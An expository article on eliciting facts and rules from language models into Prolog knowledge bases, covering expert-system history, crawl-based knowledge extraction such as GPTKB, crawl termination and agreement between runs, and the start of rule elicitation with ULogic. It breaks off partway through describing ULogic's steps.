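# Extracting facts and rules from language models for transparent, auditable reasoning

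## Language models, expert systems and logical rules

Knowledge extraction from a language model means prompting the model about a subject and recording its answers as facts and if-then rules in a logic language. An ordinary program can then draw conclusions from those statements by fixed steps, and anyone can look up the statements behind a conclusion. The method combines two branches of artificial intelligence, expert systems and language models. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, answered questions in one narrow field using rules that specialists had supplied. Language models can answer questions in almost any field, but they don't come with a list of the statements their answers are based on.

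A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words or pieces of words. Most current models work from left to right, using the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. For "Dante was born in Florence" the product begins P(Dante) × P(was | Dante) × P(born | Dante was), where the bar means "given". Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers, until the probabilities fit a very large body of text. If Florence often follows "Dante was born in" in that text, training raises the probability of Florence in that position.

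Nobody can look up Dante's birthplace by reading a language model's parameters. BERT-large, a 2018 model that is tiny by present standards, has 340 million of them, and each one helps predict many different words. Dávila Quintero, in *Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs*, compares a trained network to a compiled program, which a machine can run although its readable source code is hidden. In practice, people prompt a model to find out what it has retained. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with querying a database. A database query follows a fixed scheme and returns the stored entry, while a prompt returns the highest-scoring word, which may be wrong. The prompt returns a word even when the training text contained nothing on the subject.

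### Facts, rules and the engine that runs them

Logic languages keep knowledge in a form that people can read. The best known is Prolog, and a complete Prolog program can be as short as this:

```
written_by(hamlet, shakespeare).
birthplace(shakespeare, stratford).
located_in(stratford, england).
native_of(Person, Country) :- birthplace(Person, Town), located_in(Town, Country).
work_from(Work, Country) :- written_by(Work, Person), native_of(Person, Country).
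```

Lines 1 to 3 are facts. Each has a predicate, which names a relation, followed by the things it relates. Facts like these, with a subject, a relation and an object, are also called triples. Lines 4 and 5 are rules. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma between conditions means "and", and capitalized words are variables, which can stand for anything. Line 4 means that a person is a native of a country if the person's birthplace is some town and that town is in that country. Together, the five lines form a knowledge base.

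An inference engine is a program that derives conclusions from a knowledge base. Prolog's built-in engine uses backward chaining, which starts from the question and looks for statements that would answer it. For example, the query `?- work_from(hamlet, Where).` asks which country *Hamlet* comes from.

1. The query matches the conclusion of line 5, with `Work` set to `hamlet`. The engine now has two things to prove: `written_by(hamlet, Person)` and `native_of(Person, Where)`.
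2. Line 1 proves `written_by(hamlet, Person)` and sets `Person` to `shakespeare`. That leaves `native_of(shakespeare, Where)`.
3. This matches the conclusion of line 4, so the engine replaces it with the two conditions of that rule, `birthplace(shakespeare, Town)` and `located_in(Town, Where)`.
4. Line 2 proves the condition about the birthplace and sets `Town` to `stratford`.
5. Line 3 proves `located_in(stratford, Where)` and sets `Where` to `england`. Nothing is left to prove, and Prolog prints the answer.

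The proof trace is the record of the lines used, here 5, 1, 4, 2 and 3. An engine can also work in the opposite direction, called forward chaining, by starting from the facts and applying whatever rules they satisfy. It would then derive that Shakespeare was a native of England before anyone asked about *Hamlet*.

The engine guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the statements. If line 3 read `located_in(stratford, canada)`, which is true of the Stratford in Ontario, the same five steps would lead to the conclusion that *Hamlet* comes from Canada. The answer would be wrong even though the logic was valid, but a reader could use the proof trace to find the faulty line. This matters for any system that divides the work as *Euclid-MCP* (Bogliolo, 2026) describes, with a language model supplying the facts and rules and a Prolog engine doing all the deduction. Moving the deduction out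 of the model removes mistakes of deduction but not mistakes in the facts and rules.

Many real-world rules are default rules, which hold unless a stated exception applies. Prolog normally works under the closed-world assumption, which means it treats any statement it cannot derive as false.

### How expert systems got their rules

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on the choice of antibiotics. The group wrote it in Lisp, not Prolog, but it had the same two parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine, and it relied mainly on backward chaining. As its builders recall in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, drew the medical knowledge for the rules from meetings with two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. He quickly produced a working prototype that could show them the consequences of the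 rules they had stated at each meeting. The group had first considered storing the knowledge as a network of linked concepts, and chose rules partly because the physicians could follow and criticise a chain of them.

The same group prints an example rule from 1974 in *Knowledge Engineering*: if an organism from a blood culture is a gram-negative, rod-shaped bacterium that grows without oxygen, and it probably entered through the gut, then there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale up to 1) that it is a *Bacteroides*. The group developed such rules by repeating a cycle. The physician told a "knowledge engineer" what to add or change, and the engineer edited the knowledge base and reran old cases. If an old case now came out wrong, the two discussed it and started again. Otherwise, the physician tried new cases until one failed, and then they also started again.

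The group regarded the slowness of this loop as one of the key problems in building an expert system, and it became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Communication was part of the problem, because the engineer knew far less medicine than the physician, and the words a specialist uses with a novice are often too coarse for a program that has to perform at a specialist's level. The group also had to qualify its assumptions that a physician could write a new rule without looking at the others and without learning how the engine would use it. Some experts could judge how strong a new rule should be only by comparing it with similar rules already in the system.

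Feigenbaum (1977) raised a harder problem in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that much of an expert's knowledge is private because the expert is unable to state it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." This knowledge emerges only through patient questioning about many particular cases. Yet his example of PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disorders, shows that the work could sometimes go quickly. PUFF reused MYCIN's inference engine without the rules about infections. Its 55 rules took less than 50 hours with the expert and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time. On 150 new cases, its diagnoses agreed with the expert's between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disorder and on how strictly a match was defined. However, PUFF covered only one kind of laboratory test, and the project started with a finished engine and a hundred carefully chosen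 cases.

Expert systems still cost money to maintain after their rules were written. XCON, also known as R1, worked out complete and consistent configurations for the Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, puts a typical machine at about 90 components and dates the program's regular use from January 1980. According to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98% and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, but it needed expensive rewriting to stay in operation. The bottleneck therefore restricted expert systems to places where the answers were valuable enough to justify the cost of the interviews and the upkeep.

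### A statute as a logic program

One way to avoid the interviews was to choose a field whose rules were already written down. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) did this with the 1981 statute that defines British citizenship. One student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into logic in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. The translation came to roughly 500 rules, nine times as many as PUFF had. By December, about 150 of them, covering the acquisition of citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Sergot and colleagues say the work was easy because the law is so well documented that the problem of getting knowledge out of an expert hardly arises.

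The first section of the Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled there. This becomes one rule about birth, with further rules for what makes a parent qualify. When a user asked whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, the program chained backwards from the question and requested the facts it lacked, such as his date of birth and his father's name. The user could type "why" to see which rule had prompted a request. Once the program had confirmed that Peter was a citizen, the user could type "how" to see the rule and the established conditions behind the answer, and could then ask the same about any of those conditions. Where the Act was vague, as with the requirement of good character, the program could return a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen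 if he is of good character.

The translation still took much trial and error. The first version of the birth rule concluded only that someone was a citizen. A later subsection turned out to depend on which provision had conferred the citizenship, so the rule needed both a date and a section number. Another provision lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, so being someone's parent also had to hold at a date, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Once there were hundreds of rules, the difficulty of making a change was, in the authors' words, "largely a matter of luck". They compare this to mathematics, where one can prove theorems rigorously from axioms but no equally rigorous procedure justifies the axioms. If rules translated from a statute can't be rigorously justified, even though the translator can compare each one with the official text, then rules without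 such a text are even harder to justify.

### Language models as a way round the interviews

Most fields have nothing like a statute, but they do have a large literature, and language models train on much of it. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed using the models themselves as a store of triples. To find Dante's birthplace, one gives the model "Dante was born in ___" and takes the word it predicts. Nobody had to design a scheme of relations in advance or annotate any text, and users could ask about any relation that fits in a sentence. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly.

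Petroni and colleagues tested six models in this way. On a set of general-knowledge questions, BERT-large had the right word among its ten best guesses 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base that a system trained for the purpose had extracted from text. This was a striking result for a model with no training on the task, but a knowledge base has to store one answer, not ten candidates. When only the best guess counted, Jiang and colleagues report that the smaller BERT-base scored 31.1% across 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database. Always guessing the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%.

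The answers also depended on the wording. BERT ranked Intel first when given the phrase "DirectX is developed by", but correctly ranked Microsoft first when the blank came before "released the DirectX". Jiang and colleagues collected many phrasings and combined the predictions, which raised the score from 31.1% to 39.6% without changing the model. They conclude that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model has retained. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research, reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when experimenters added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt, and that the model could guess some answers from surface cues in the words.

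Unlike BERT, which filled in one blank, a current language model can return a list of concepts and relations in a format that a program can read. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, replace the interviewed expert with such a model. Their software prompts the model about a topic and converts the replies into Prolog, and a human expert then checks and corrects the file. They expect this method to produce more material than an expert could dictate.

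The expert then spends time checking statements, and the time saved depends on how many are wrong and how easily a specialist can spot the errors. Feigenbaum remarked that no medical textbook of the time recorded PUFF's rules. A model that learned from text is a promising source for what a field has written down, but it is doubtful for knowledge that practitioners have never put into words.

### Three meanings of "extraction"

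Researchers use the word "extraction" for three different jobs, and evidence that one of them works is not evidence for the others.

*Elicitation* is prompting a model to state what it has retained from training, without giving it a source document. Petroni's fill-in-the-blank prompts and Garrido-Merchán and Puente's generation of Prolog files are both examples. The resulting statements are judged by whether they are true of the world.

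*Translation* starts from a document. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) have language models write rules from authoritative texts such as immigration requirements, and a separate engine applies the rules to individual cases. Their company, Aethis, is deploying the system. The language model does the translation that Sadri did in 1983, and the test is whether the rules match the text.

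*Explaining the model* means finding rules that describe how the network itself arrives at its outputs. A rule that is true of the world can fail as an explanation, because the network may reach the same answer another way. Dávila Quintero expressly aims for rules that are correct about the domain, regardless of the network's own pattern of inputs and outputs, so his "decompiling" is not an explanation in this sense. In a small example of how easily the two are confused, he trained a toy network on three strings of Prolog-like symbols, and it completed one string with exactly the letter that follows from the rule in that string. An onlooker might conclude that the network had applied the rule, when it had only learned to predict the next character.

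Elicitation is the main subject of what follows. The work runs through these steps:

1. Choose a narrow domain and prompt the model for its concepts and relations.
2. Prompt for the rules that connect them, with their exceptions.
3. Write the answers in a logic language and make sure that the program runs.
4. Check the statements against outside sources to measure how many are true.
5. Correct or remove the ones that are wrong, biased or impossible to verify.
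6. Turn to documents or labelled examples where the model's memory will not do.
7. Audit the finished knowledge base and the proof traces of its conclusions.

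## Prompting a model for concepts and relations

A single prompt about a topic returns a short list of facts that leaves most of the things it mentions unexplained. A reply about Plato, for example, may mention the theory of forms without connecting it to anything else. In recursive elicitation, a program prompts the model about a starting concept, picks out the concepts in the reply, prompts the model about each of those, and repeats until it reaches a limit or finds nothing new. Researchers also call this crawling, after the programs that explore the web by following links.

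### A crawl with fixed limits

Garrido-Merchán and Puente set out the procedure as a short algorithm. The user supplies a root concept, a breadth *h* and a depth *d*. The breadth is the largest number of related concepts that the model may return for one query. The depth is the number of steps from the root beyond which the program stops querying. The program keeps a queue of concepts that await a query and a list of visited concepts, which it has already queried. It then repeats these steps:

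1. Take the first concept from the queue. Skip it if it is on the visited list or lies more than *d* steps from the root.
2. Otherwise, put it on the visited list and prompt the model for up to *h* related concepts and for the relations between them, each with a short explanation.
3. Read the reply. It comes in JSON, a text format with named fields, so the program can tell concepts from relations without having to interpret prose.
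4. For each concept in the reply, write one fact that declares it a concept and another that links it to the concept just queried. If it is not on the visited list, add it to the end of the queue, one step further from the root.
5. For each relation in the reply, write a fact with that relation as its predicate. Keep the model's explanation next to it as a comment, which Prolog ignores but a human checker can read.
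6. Remove duplicate facts.

The program adds new concepts to the end of the queue, so it finishes everything at one distance from the root before it moves further out, an order called breadth-first. When the queue is empty, the program checks the file's syntax with SWI-Prolog, a free version of the language. It relies on standard spelling to remove duplicates, so it catches two copies of one fact but not two different names for one thing.

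### One expansion of "Plato"

Garrido-Merchán and Puente ran the program on Plato with a breadth of 30 and depths from 0 to 3, using the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. A smaller case with *h* = 3, *d* = 1 and made-up replies is enough to show how it works. The program starts with `plato` in the queue at distance 0, takes it out and prompts the model. Suppose the reply lists three concepts and two relations. The program writes:

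```
concept(theory_of_forms).
related_to(theory_of_forms, plato).
concept(allegory_of_the_cave).
related_to(allegory_of_the_cave, plato).
concept(philosopher_king).
related_to(philosopher_king, plato).
% Explanation: Plato held that perfect, unchanging forms exist.
developed_by(theory_of_forms, plato).
% Explanation: Plato was a follower of Socrates.
influenced_by(plato, socrates).
```

The program adds the three concepts to the queue at distance 1. It leaves out Socrates because the model mentions him only in a relation, and the program queues only what the model lists as a concept.

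The theory of forms comes next. Suppose the reply lists Plato, the allegory of the cave and the divided line, which is Plato's image for the levels of knowledge. Plato is already on the visited list, so the program writes the facts about him but does not queue him again. It adds the divided line to the queue at distance 2. It also adds a second copy of the allegory at that distance, because it has not yet queried the first. The program then queries the allegory and the philosopher king, both at distance 1. It skips everything left in the queue, because each entry is either on the visited list, like the second copy of the allegory, or too far from the root, like the divided line. The crawl ends after four queries.

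The divided line stays in the knowledge base even though the program never prompted the model about it. The outermost layer of every such crawl consists of names like this one, which have few facts attached to them.

In the full-size run, the concepts included Plato's theories, his life and works, and the thinkers he influenced. Garrido-Merchán and Puente repeated the exercise with Grok 3. Like Claude, Grok 3 returned the philosopher king, the three-part soul and the allegory of the cave, but it also returned Platonic love, which was not among Claude's main concepts.

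### Counting the queries

The program makes one query at distance 0 and at most *h* at distance 1. Each of those *h* replies can name *h* new concepts, so there are at most *h*² queries at distance 2, and so on. The largest possible number of queries is therefore

N = 1 + h + h² + … + h^d

With *h* = 10 and *d* = 2, this gives 1 + 10 + 100 = 111. With *h* = 30 and *d* = 2, the total is 1 + 30 + 900 = 931, and one more step of depth raises it to 27,931. Garrido-Merchán and Puente's table lists 961 and 29,791 for the last two cases, which are 31² and 31³ rather than the sums their formula gives. The error is small, and either way each extra step of depth multiplies the work by about *h*.

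Real crawls need fewer queries because concepts recur and stored replies can be reused. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that this caching saves 15 to 25% of queries, which would reduce 931 queries to between 700 and 790.

Checking the results takes more work than making the queries. Each reply can add 2*h* `concept` and `related_to` facts alone, so 931 queries at a breadth of 30 could produce almost 56,000 of them before the program removes duplicates. Garrido-Merchán and Puente kept each knowledge base to nearly 300 lines for their accuracy test. *h* and *d* have to stay small if a human expert is to read every line.

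### Crawling without a topic

The GPTKB project, centred on the Technical University of Dresden, applies the same idea without a fixed breadth or set topic. It aims to record as much as possible of what a model has retained, including things nobody would have thought to ask about. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) started with Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who described a system of linked documents in 1945. They prompted a model for everything it had on Bush in the form of triples, then used the objects of those triples, such as MIT and his birthplace of Everett, Massachusetts, as the next subjects. They consider the choice of starting subject unimportant because general knowledge is so densely connected. The crawl reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three.

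Deciding which objects to pursue is harder. The object of a triple may be a person or a place, but also a date, a web address or half a sentence. The first attempts collected translations and facts about words. Standard software for spotting names did not help, because it was trained mostly on whole sentences and a crawl produces isolated labels. Hu and colleagues therefore had the language model sort the objects. Named entities, such as particular people, organisations and works of art, go into the queue, and everything else stays in the knowledge base as a plain value.

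A label without context can still mislead the model. For example, 01099 is both a postcode in Dresden and the name of a band. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) solves this by showing the model the whole triple when it classifies an object. That paper presents GPTKB 2.0, the third version of GPTKB. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the second.

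| Version | Model | Entities | Triples | Running time | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | 27 hours | $3,500 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | 18 days | $14,136 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | 70 days | $6,992 |

A thousand triples cost about 3.5 cents in the first version, 14 cents in the second and 18 cents in the third. The third is the slowest because it checks during the crawl whether each new name refers to something already in the knowledge base, whereas the earlier versions cleaned up after the crawl. None of the three is complete. The first two crawls stopped at the researchers' ten-step limit with names still in the queue.

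In the 2026 run, sorting objects into entities and plain values took 33.7 million of the 47.7 million calls, while eliciting facts took about 1 million. The calls for facts still made up 59.5% of the bill, or roughly 0.4 cents per call, because they used the more expensive model and produced long replies. At that price, the 931 queries about Plato would cost about $4 and the 27,931 queries would cost about $116, though replies with 30 concepts and explanations might be longer and cost more. For a single domain, the queries would therefore cost far less than a specialist's time.

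### Fixed or free vocabulary

Garrido-Merchán and Puente use a fixed vocabulary of relations, with five general predicates such as `causes` and about 30 more for philosophy, literature, the arts and history. The program classifies the root topic and adapts its prompts to that field. A user can also restrict it to four predicates (`concept`, `related_to`, `implies` and `causes`). Hu and colleagues instead let the model name relations freely. The 2024 crawl produced 788,000 different relation names, including `instanceOf`, `isA` and `InstanceOf`, which all mean the same thing. A program that merges similar names reduced the total only to 567,000.

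A free vocabulary is useful for finding out what a model has retained. It produced 84,000 triples about art styles and 24,000 about people's hobbies, relations that Wikidata doesn't have. But it works badly for drawing conclusions, because a rule with the condition `written_by(Work, Person)` cannot use a fact whose predicate is `author`. The engine fails to reach the conclusion and gives no warning.

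An expert system therefore needs a fixed vocabulary, or at least a thorough clean-up. But when no predicate on a fixed list suits a fact, the model can either leave the fact out or use a vague predicate. Garrido-Merchán and Puente's list includes two vague predicates, `related_to` and `relates_to`, which are redundant. A fact such as `related_to(philosopher_king, plato)` is true but lets an engine infer very little. Even `implies` only names a relation between two concepts, so Prolog derives nothing from an `implies` fact until someone adds a rule for using it.

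Between these two extremes, the model can draw up the vocabulary first. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods that do something like this. In CoVe (Parović and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a scheme of relations for a whole domain and then fills it in, which produced between 53,000 and 153,000 triples per domain for books and landmarks. In LMCRAWL (Cohen and colleagues, 2023), the model lists the relations that apply to one entity, and the program then prompts for the objects of each relation. This yielded about 70 triples per seed on average. Hu and colleagues dropped the separate step for relations because it multiplies the number of queries. That is a serious drawback when crawling millions of entities, but much less of one for a few hundred concepts.

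### How many facts to request

Hu and colleagues found in 2024 that, without guidance on quantity, the models they tried returned about the same number of triples for every subject, although one would expect far more about Einstein than about a minor official. They therefore added to the prompt that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only 5 or 10. They also told the model to return an empty list for a subject it had no facts about. With this instruction, the model returned facts for only half of the 5.8 million names that the program submitted.

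The numbers in the prompt also influenced how many triples the model returned. About 860,000 entities ended up with 10 triples and another 66,000 with 50, and most of the rest had close to 10 or 50. These clusters can hardly reflect how much the model had retained about each subject, and the suggested range probably shortened some answers and padded others. For the 2026 version, Hu and colleagues lowered the upper range to between 25 and 50.

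The breadth *h* carries the same risk. A model may have only a dozen good concepts for a narrow topic, so a prompt for 30 could produce weak ones, each of which then gets its own query. It seems wise to tell the model that it may return fewer.

### Narrow or open domain

An open crawl can turn up unexpected material, but in an expert system irrelevant material is a burden because somebody has to check it. Garrido-Merchán and Puente's algorithm keeps the crawl on its subject only by limiting the distance from the root. A crawl that starts at Plato can still reach computers in three steps, through Aristotle and logic.

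A topic limit inside every prompt is a more direct safeguard. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) added an instruction to the GPTKB prompts to return an empty list for any subject outside the chosen topic. They gave the model the same limit when it sorted the objects. A little off-topic material still got through, and their crawl of ancient Babylon picked up the Valley of the Kings, which is in Egypt. But the limit kept the crawl small enough for one specialist to survey.

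### Which model to prompt

Before the 2026 run, Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of one model on 100 entities. GPT-5.1 returned a median of 47 triples per entity, GPT-5-mini 33 and GPT-5-nano 8. The share of true triples did not rise steadily with size, so the gain from the largest model was mainly in quantity. GPT-5-mini was slightly better than GPT-5.1 at sorting objects into named entities and plain values, at a much lower price, so the project uses both. GPT-5-nano correctly labelled only 57% of the plain values and labelled the rest as named entities. In a crawl, each such mistake makes the program query the model about a date or a phrase as if it were an entity.

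Price has limited these choices in the past. In 2024, Hu and colleagues estimated that a full run with GPT-4o, then the strongest model available to them, would cost about $825,000. They assumed that the number of facts would grow in proportion to the model's estimated size.

### Whether a crawl comes to an end

A crawl with a fixed breadth and depth always ends, but without those limits it ends only if the model stops producing new names. The large GPTKB runs never reached that point, so it was unclear whether the model would ever stop.

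Giordano and Razniewski tested this on three topics small enough to exhaust: ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German shares. Using GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, they crawled each topic ten times from the same seed, and all 30 crawls ended on their own. The crawls found an average of 163 entities for the comedy, 274 for the share index and 1,670 for Babylon. The Babylon crawls took about three hours each and went about 20 steps from the seed, King Hammurabi.

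They then varied the conditions for Babylon. Ten crawls from different seeds all ended, including one that started from the minor goddess Tashmetum. So did ten crawls at a higher temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often. When the researchers varied the language, the crawls in English, Russian, Spanish, Turkish, Swedish, Arabic and Polish ended, but they had to stop the Italian, German and French ones after 96 hours. The amount of text in each language on the web does not explain the difference. There was only one crawl per language, so a second Italian crawl might have ended normally.

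The choice of model mattered even more:

| Model | Babylon crawls that ended | Running time | Entities | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 3 hours | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 737 | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
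| Teuken 7b | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 5,199 | 16,550 |

The runaway crawls went wrong in several ways. The Italian one kept producing longer versions of names it already had, such as "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" after "government of Elam". Llama 4 Scout produced fake Wikidata-style catalogue numbers and treated them as entities. It also went off topic, to the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. DeepSeek-R1 accepted "section of Babylon" as a named entity. Teuken, a small European model, often broke the output format and repeatedly added the syllable "mu" to a king's name. The program counted each longer string as a new entity.

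Giordano and Razniewski suspect that these crawls did not end because of two known weaknesses of language models, which tend to fall into loops and to become wordy when they run out of knowledge. They did not test either explanation, and they can't rule out that some of the crawls would have ended eventually.

A depth limit would have been a poor safeguard, because Llama 4 Scout's crawl was only 25 steps from the seed when it reached 440,000 entities, while gpt-oss-120b's ended normally after 23. Capping the total number of queries or checking the newest names in the queue would have caught the problem within hours.

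The results suggest a rule of thumb for open crawls. If a topic takes about 20 steps to exhaust, a crawl that stops at step *n* should have finished the topics it entered before step *n* − 20. A ten-step crawl therefore can't be relied on to finish a topic as large as Babylon, even if it enters that topic at the start. A stronger model may also need longer. In 2026, Hu and colleagues crawled ancient Babylon with their newer software and stopped at 2,700 entities, well above the 1,670 at which GPT-4.1-mini had run out of new ones.

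### Whether a second crawl gives the same result

Crawls of similar size can have quite different contents. Giordano and Razniewski measured the agreement between two crawls in two ways. Exact agreement is the number of names found in both crawls divided by the number found in at least one. Agreement by meaning counts a name as matched if a separate program rates it as nearly identical in meaning to a name in the other crawl.

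In their example, one crawl finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. Only Hammurabi, one of the four distinct names, is in both, so the exact agreement is 1/4. Matching by meaning also pairs Marduk Temple with Temple of Marduk, so two of the three names in the first crawl and both names in the second have a match, for an average of 83%.

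Over the ten identical Babylon crawls, exact agreement between pairs averaged 0.33, and 58% of names matched by meaning. Agreement was higher for the smaller topics, at 0.41 and 61% for the comedy and 0.51 and 69% for the share index. Well-known entities were also more stable. Exact agreement was 0.22 for Babylonian names that Wikidata doesn't list, compared with 0.51 for the quarter with the most Wikidata entries.

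The researchers then made the same comparison between crawls that differed in one respect:

| What differed between the Babylon crawls | Exact agreement | Matched by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58% |
| Seed | 0.33 | 58% |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model (only those whose crawls ended) | 0.27 | 50% |
| Language (names translated into English) | 0.06 | 28% |

The first three rows are practically the same. Identical crawls at temperature 0 disagreed as much as the crawls at temperature 1, even though a model at temperature 0 should always choose the most probable word. Turning the temperature down therefore does not make an elicited knowledge base repeatable. The figure for languages is low partly because the machine translation is itself inconsistent.

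Small differences grow as a crawl proceeds, because one omission near the root can remove a whole branch. Giordano and Razniewski examined why the second Babylon crawl had missed 20 names that the first had found. Five were present in the second crawl under slightly different names, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk". Two were present as plain values because the model had classified them differently. Three were missing because the second crawl lacked the fact that should have led to the name. For the other ten, the second crawl had never reached the entity that led to the name in the first.

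The individual replies vary too. Hammurabi himself had 14 triples in one crawl and 40 in another, while the "Celestial Bull" had seven in two of the crawls and none in the other eight. In 2024, Hu and colleagues submitted the same prompt about Vannevar Bush to GPT-4o-mini 100 times. About 21 triples came back in 52 of the replies, and about 38 in another 32. Ten replies were in a format the program could not read, and the paper does not account for the other six. The 52 shorter replies contained 79 different triples in total, nearly four times as many as a typical reply in that group, although some were paraphrases of others. On average, each triple occurred in 14 of the 52. Any one reply is therefore only a sample of what the model can produce on the subject, and a fact's absence from it is weak evidence that the model cannot produce that fact.

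### Combining several runs

Since separate crawls differ, one can run several and keep what they have in common, a technique known as ensembling. Giordano and Razniewski ran three separate groups of three Babylon crawls and kept only the entities that appeared in all three crawls of a group. The resulting lists agreed with each other by meaning in 75% of cases, up from 58% for single crawls. They were also much shorter, with 564 to 689 entities compared with about 1,670 for a single crawl.

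A less strict method is to keep every triple that occurs in at least *k* of the ten crawls. The ten Babylon crawls contained 53,320 different triples, more than 60% of which occurred in only one crawl. Of the total, 20,859 occurred in at least two crawls, 12,738 in at least three, 6,532 in at least five and 1,160 in all ten. Giordano and Razniewski chose *k* = 3 for all three topics because the number of surviving triples falls steeply up to that point and more gently afterwards. For Babylon, this leaves about as many triples as a single crawl yields, but each one occurred in at least three crawls.

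Ten crawls cost ten times as much as one, but the expense is manageable on a narrow topic. The calls to OpenAI's models for the whole study cost about $80, including trial runs. The extra crawls seem worth the money for an expert system, because the human checker doesn't have to review thousands of statements that the model produced only once. A comment beside each fact in the file could also give the number of crawls in which it appeared, to show the checker where to look first.

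However, a model that has learned a mistake can repeat it in every run, so a high count does not show that a triple is true. Giordano and Razniewski did not check how many of their triples were true, so their study does not show whether the triples that survive ensembling are more accurate than the rest. Agreement between different models does not prove that a triple is true either. In 2025, Hu and colleagues compared the triples that a GPT model and a Llama model produced about the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever. Most of the triples from both models were correct, but both gave a wrong date of birth.

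## Prompting a model for rules and their exceptions

Rules are harder to check than the facts from a crawl, which a checker can look up one at a time. A reference book can confirm that penicillin treats strep throat, but it can't confirm in the same way that a person needs to take a drug if it treats a disease they have. That rule applies to every person, drug and disease that anyone will ever add to the knowledge base, so the checker has to think of the combinations in which it fails. Such rules may also be harder to extract from a model than facts are. Writers rarely spell out principles that their readers take for granted, so the training text probably contains many more statements about particular treatments than general rules about treatment.

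The drug rule comes from ULogic, a collection of 14,647 rules that Wang, Wei and colleagues built mainly with GPT-4 in *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?* (2024). The rule is short and sounds right but leads to dangerous conclusions, so it is a good example to follow from the first prompt to a corrected version.

### Facts about implication and working rules

One of the predicates in Garrido-Merchán and Puente's fixed vocabulary is `implies`, so their files can appear to contain rules. On a medical topic, a file might include this line:

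```
implies(strep_throat, penicillin).
```

Even if the knowledge base also states that Ana has strep throat, the engine needs a rule that uses the pair:

```
has_disease(ana, strep_throat).
needs_to_take(Person, Drug) :- has_disease(Person, Disease), implies(Disease, Drug).
```

Now the engine concludes that Ana needs to take penicillin. But if the model can use `implies` for any connection, it might also return `implies(strep_throat, inflammation)`, and the engine would then conclude that Ana needs to take inflammation. The rule works only if it uses a predicate with one exact meaning, such as `treats`.

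Stored pairs can be very useful when someone has defined them precisely and written rules for them. To answer questions about everyday physics, *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming* (Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) stores pairs such as `qplus(friction, heat)`, meaning that the two quantities rise together, and `qminus(friction, speed)`, meaning that one falls as the other rises. A program applies handwritten rules to these pairs. From the fact that a toy car rolls further on a wood floor than on a carpet, it concludes that the carpet has more friction. Curie, a small version of GPT-3, answered 85.2% of the test questions correctly when it only had to translate them into predicates for this program, and 63.5% when it had to answer them directly. The much larger Davinci scored 90.5% either way.

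Garrido-Merchán and Puente describe no rules of this kind. Their algorithm writes only facts, which have no conditions. They mention that some lines in the files are "Prolog utilities", which could be helper rules, but they don't explain them. They confirmed that 25 generated files ran, but their test only loaded each file and queried one concept, which requires only a fact. A user can look up who influenced Plato in such a file, but the engine needs rules with conditions to reach a conclusion about a new case, and somebody has to write or elicit those rules.

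### How ULogic generated its rules

Wang and colleagues started from conclusions and worked backwards to the conditions. The drug rule shows what happens at each step:

1. **Choose a conclusion.** The program picks two of 32 general types, such as Person and Drug, and prompts GPT-4 for predicates that could connect them. One result is `NeedToConsume(Person X, Drug Y)`. For some subjects the program also adds the negative version, such as `CanNotEat` alongside `CanEat`.
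2. **Generate premises.** GPT-4 receives the conclusion and two worked examples, and returns conditions that would lead to it, in both Prolog and English. Here the conditions are that the person has disease Z and that the drug can treat disease Z.
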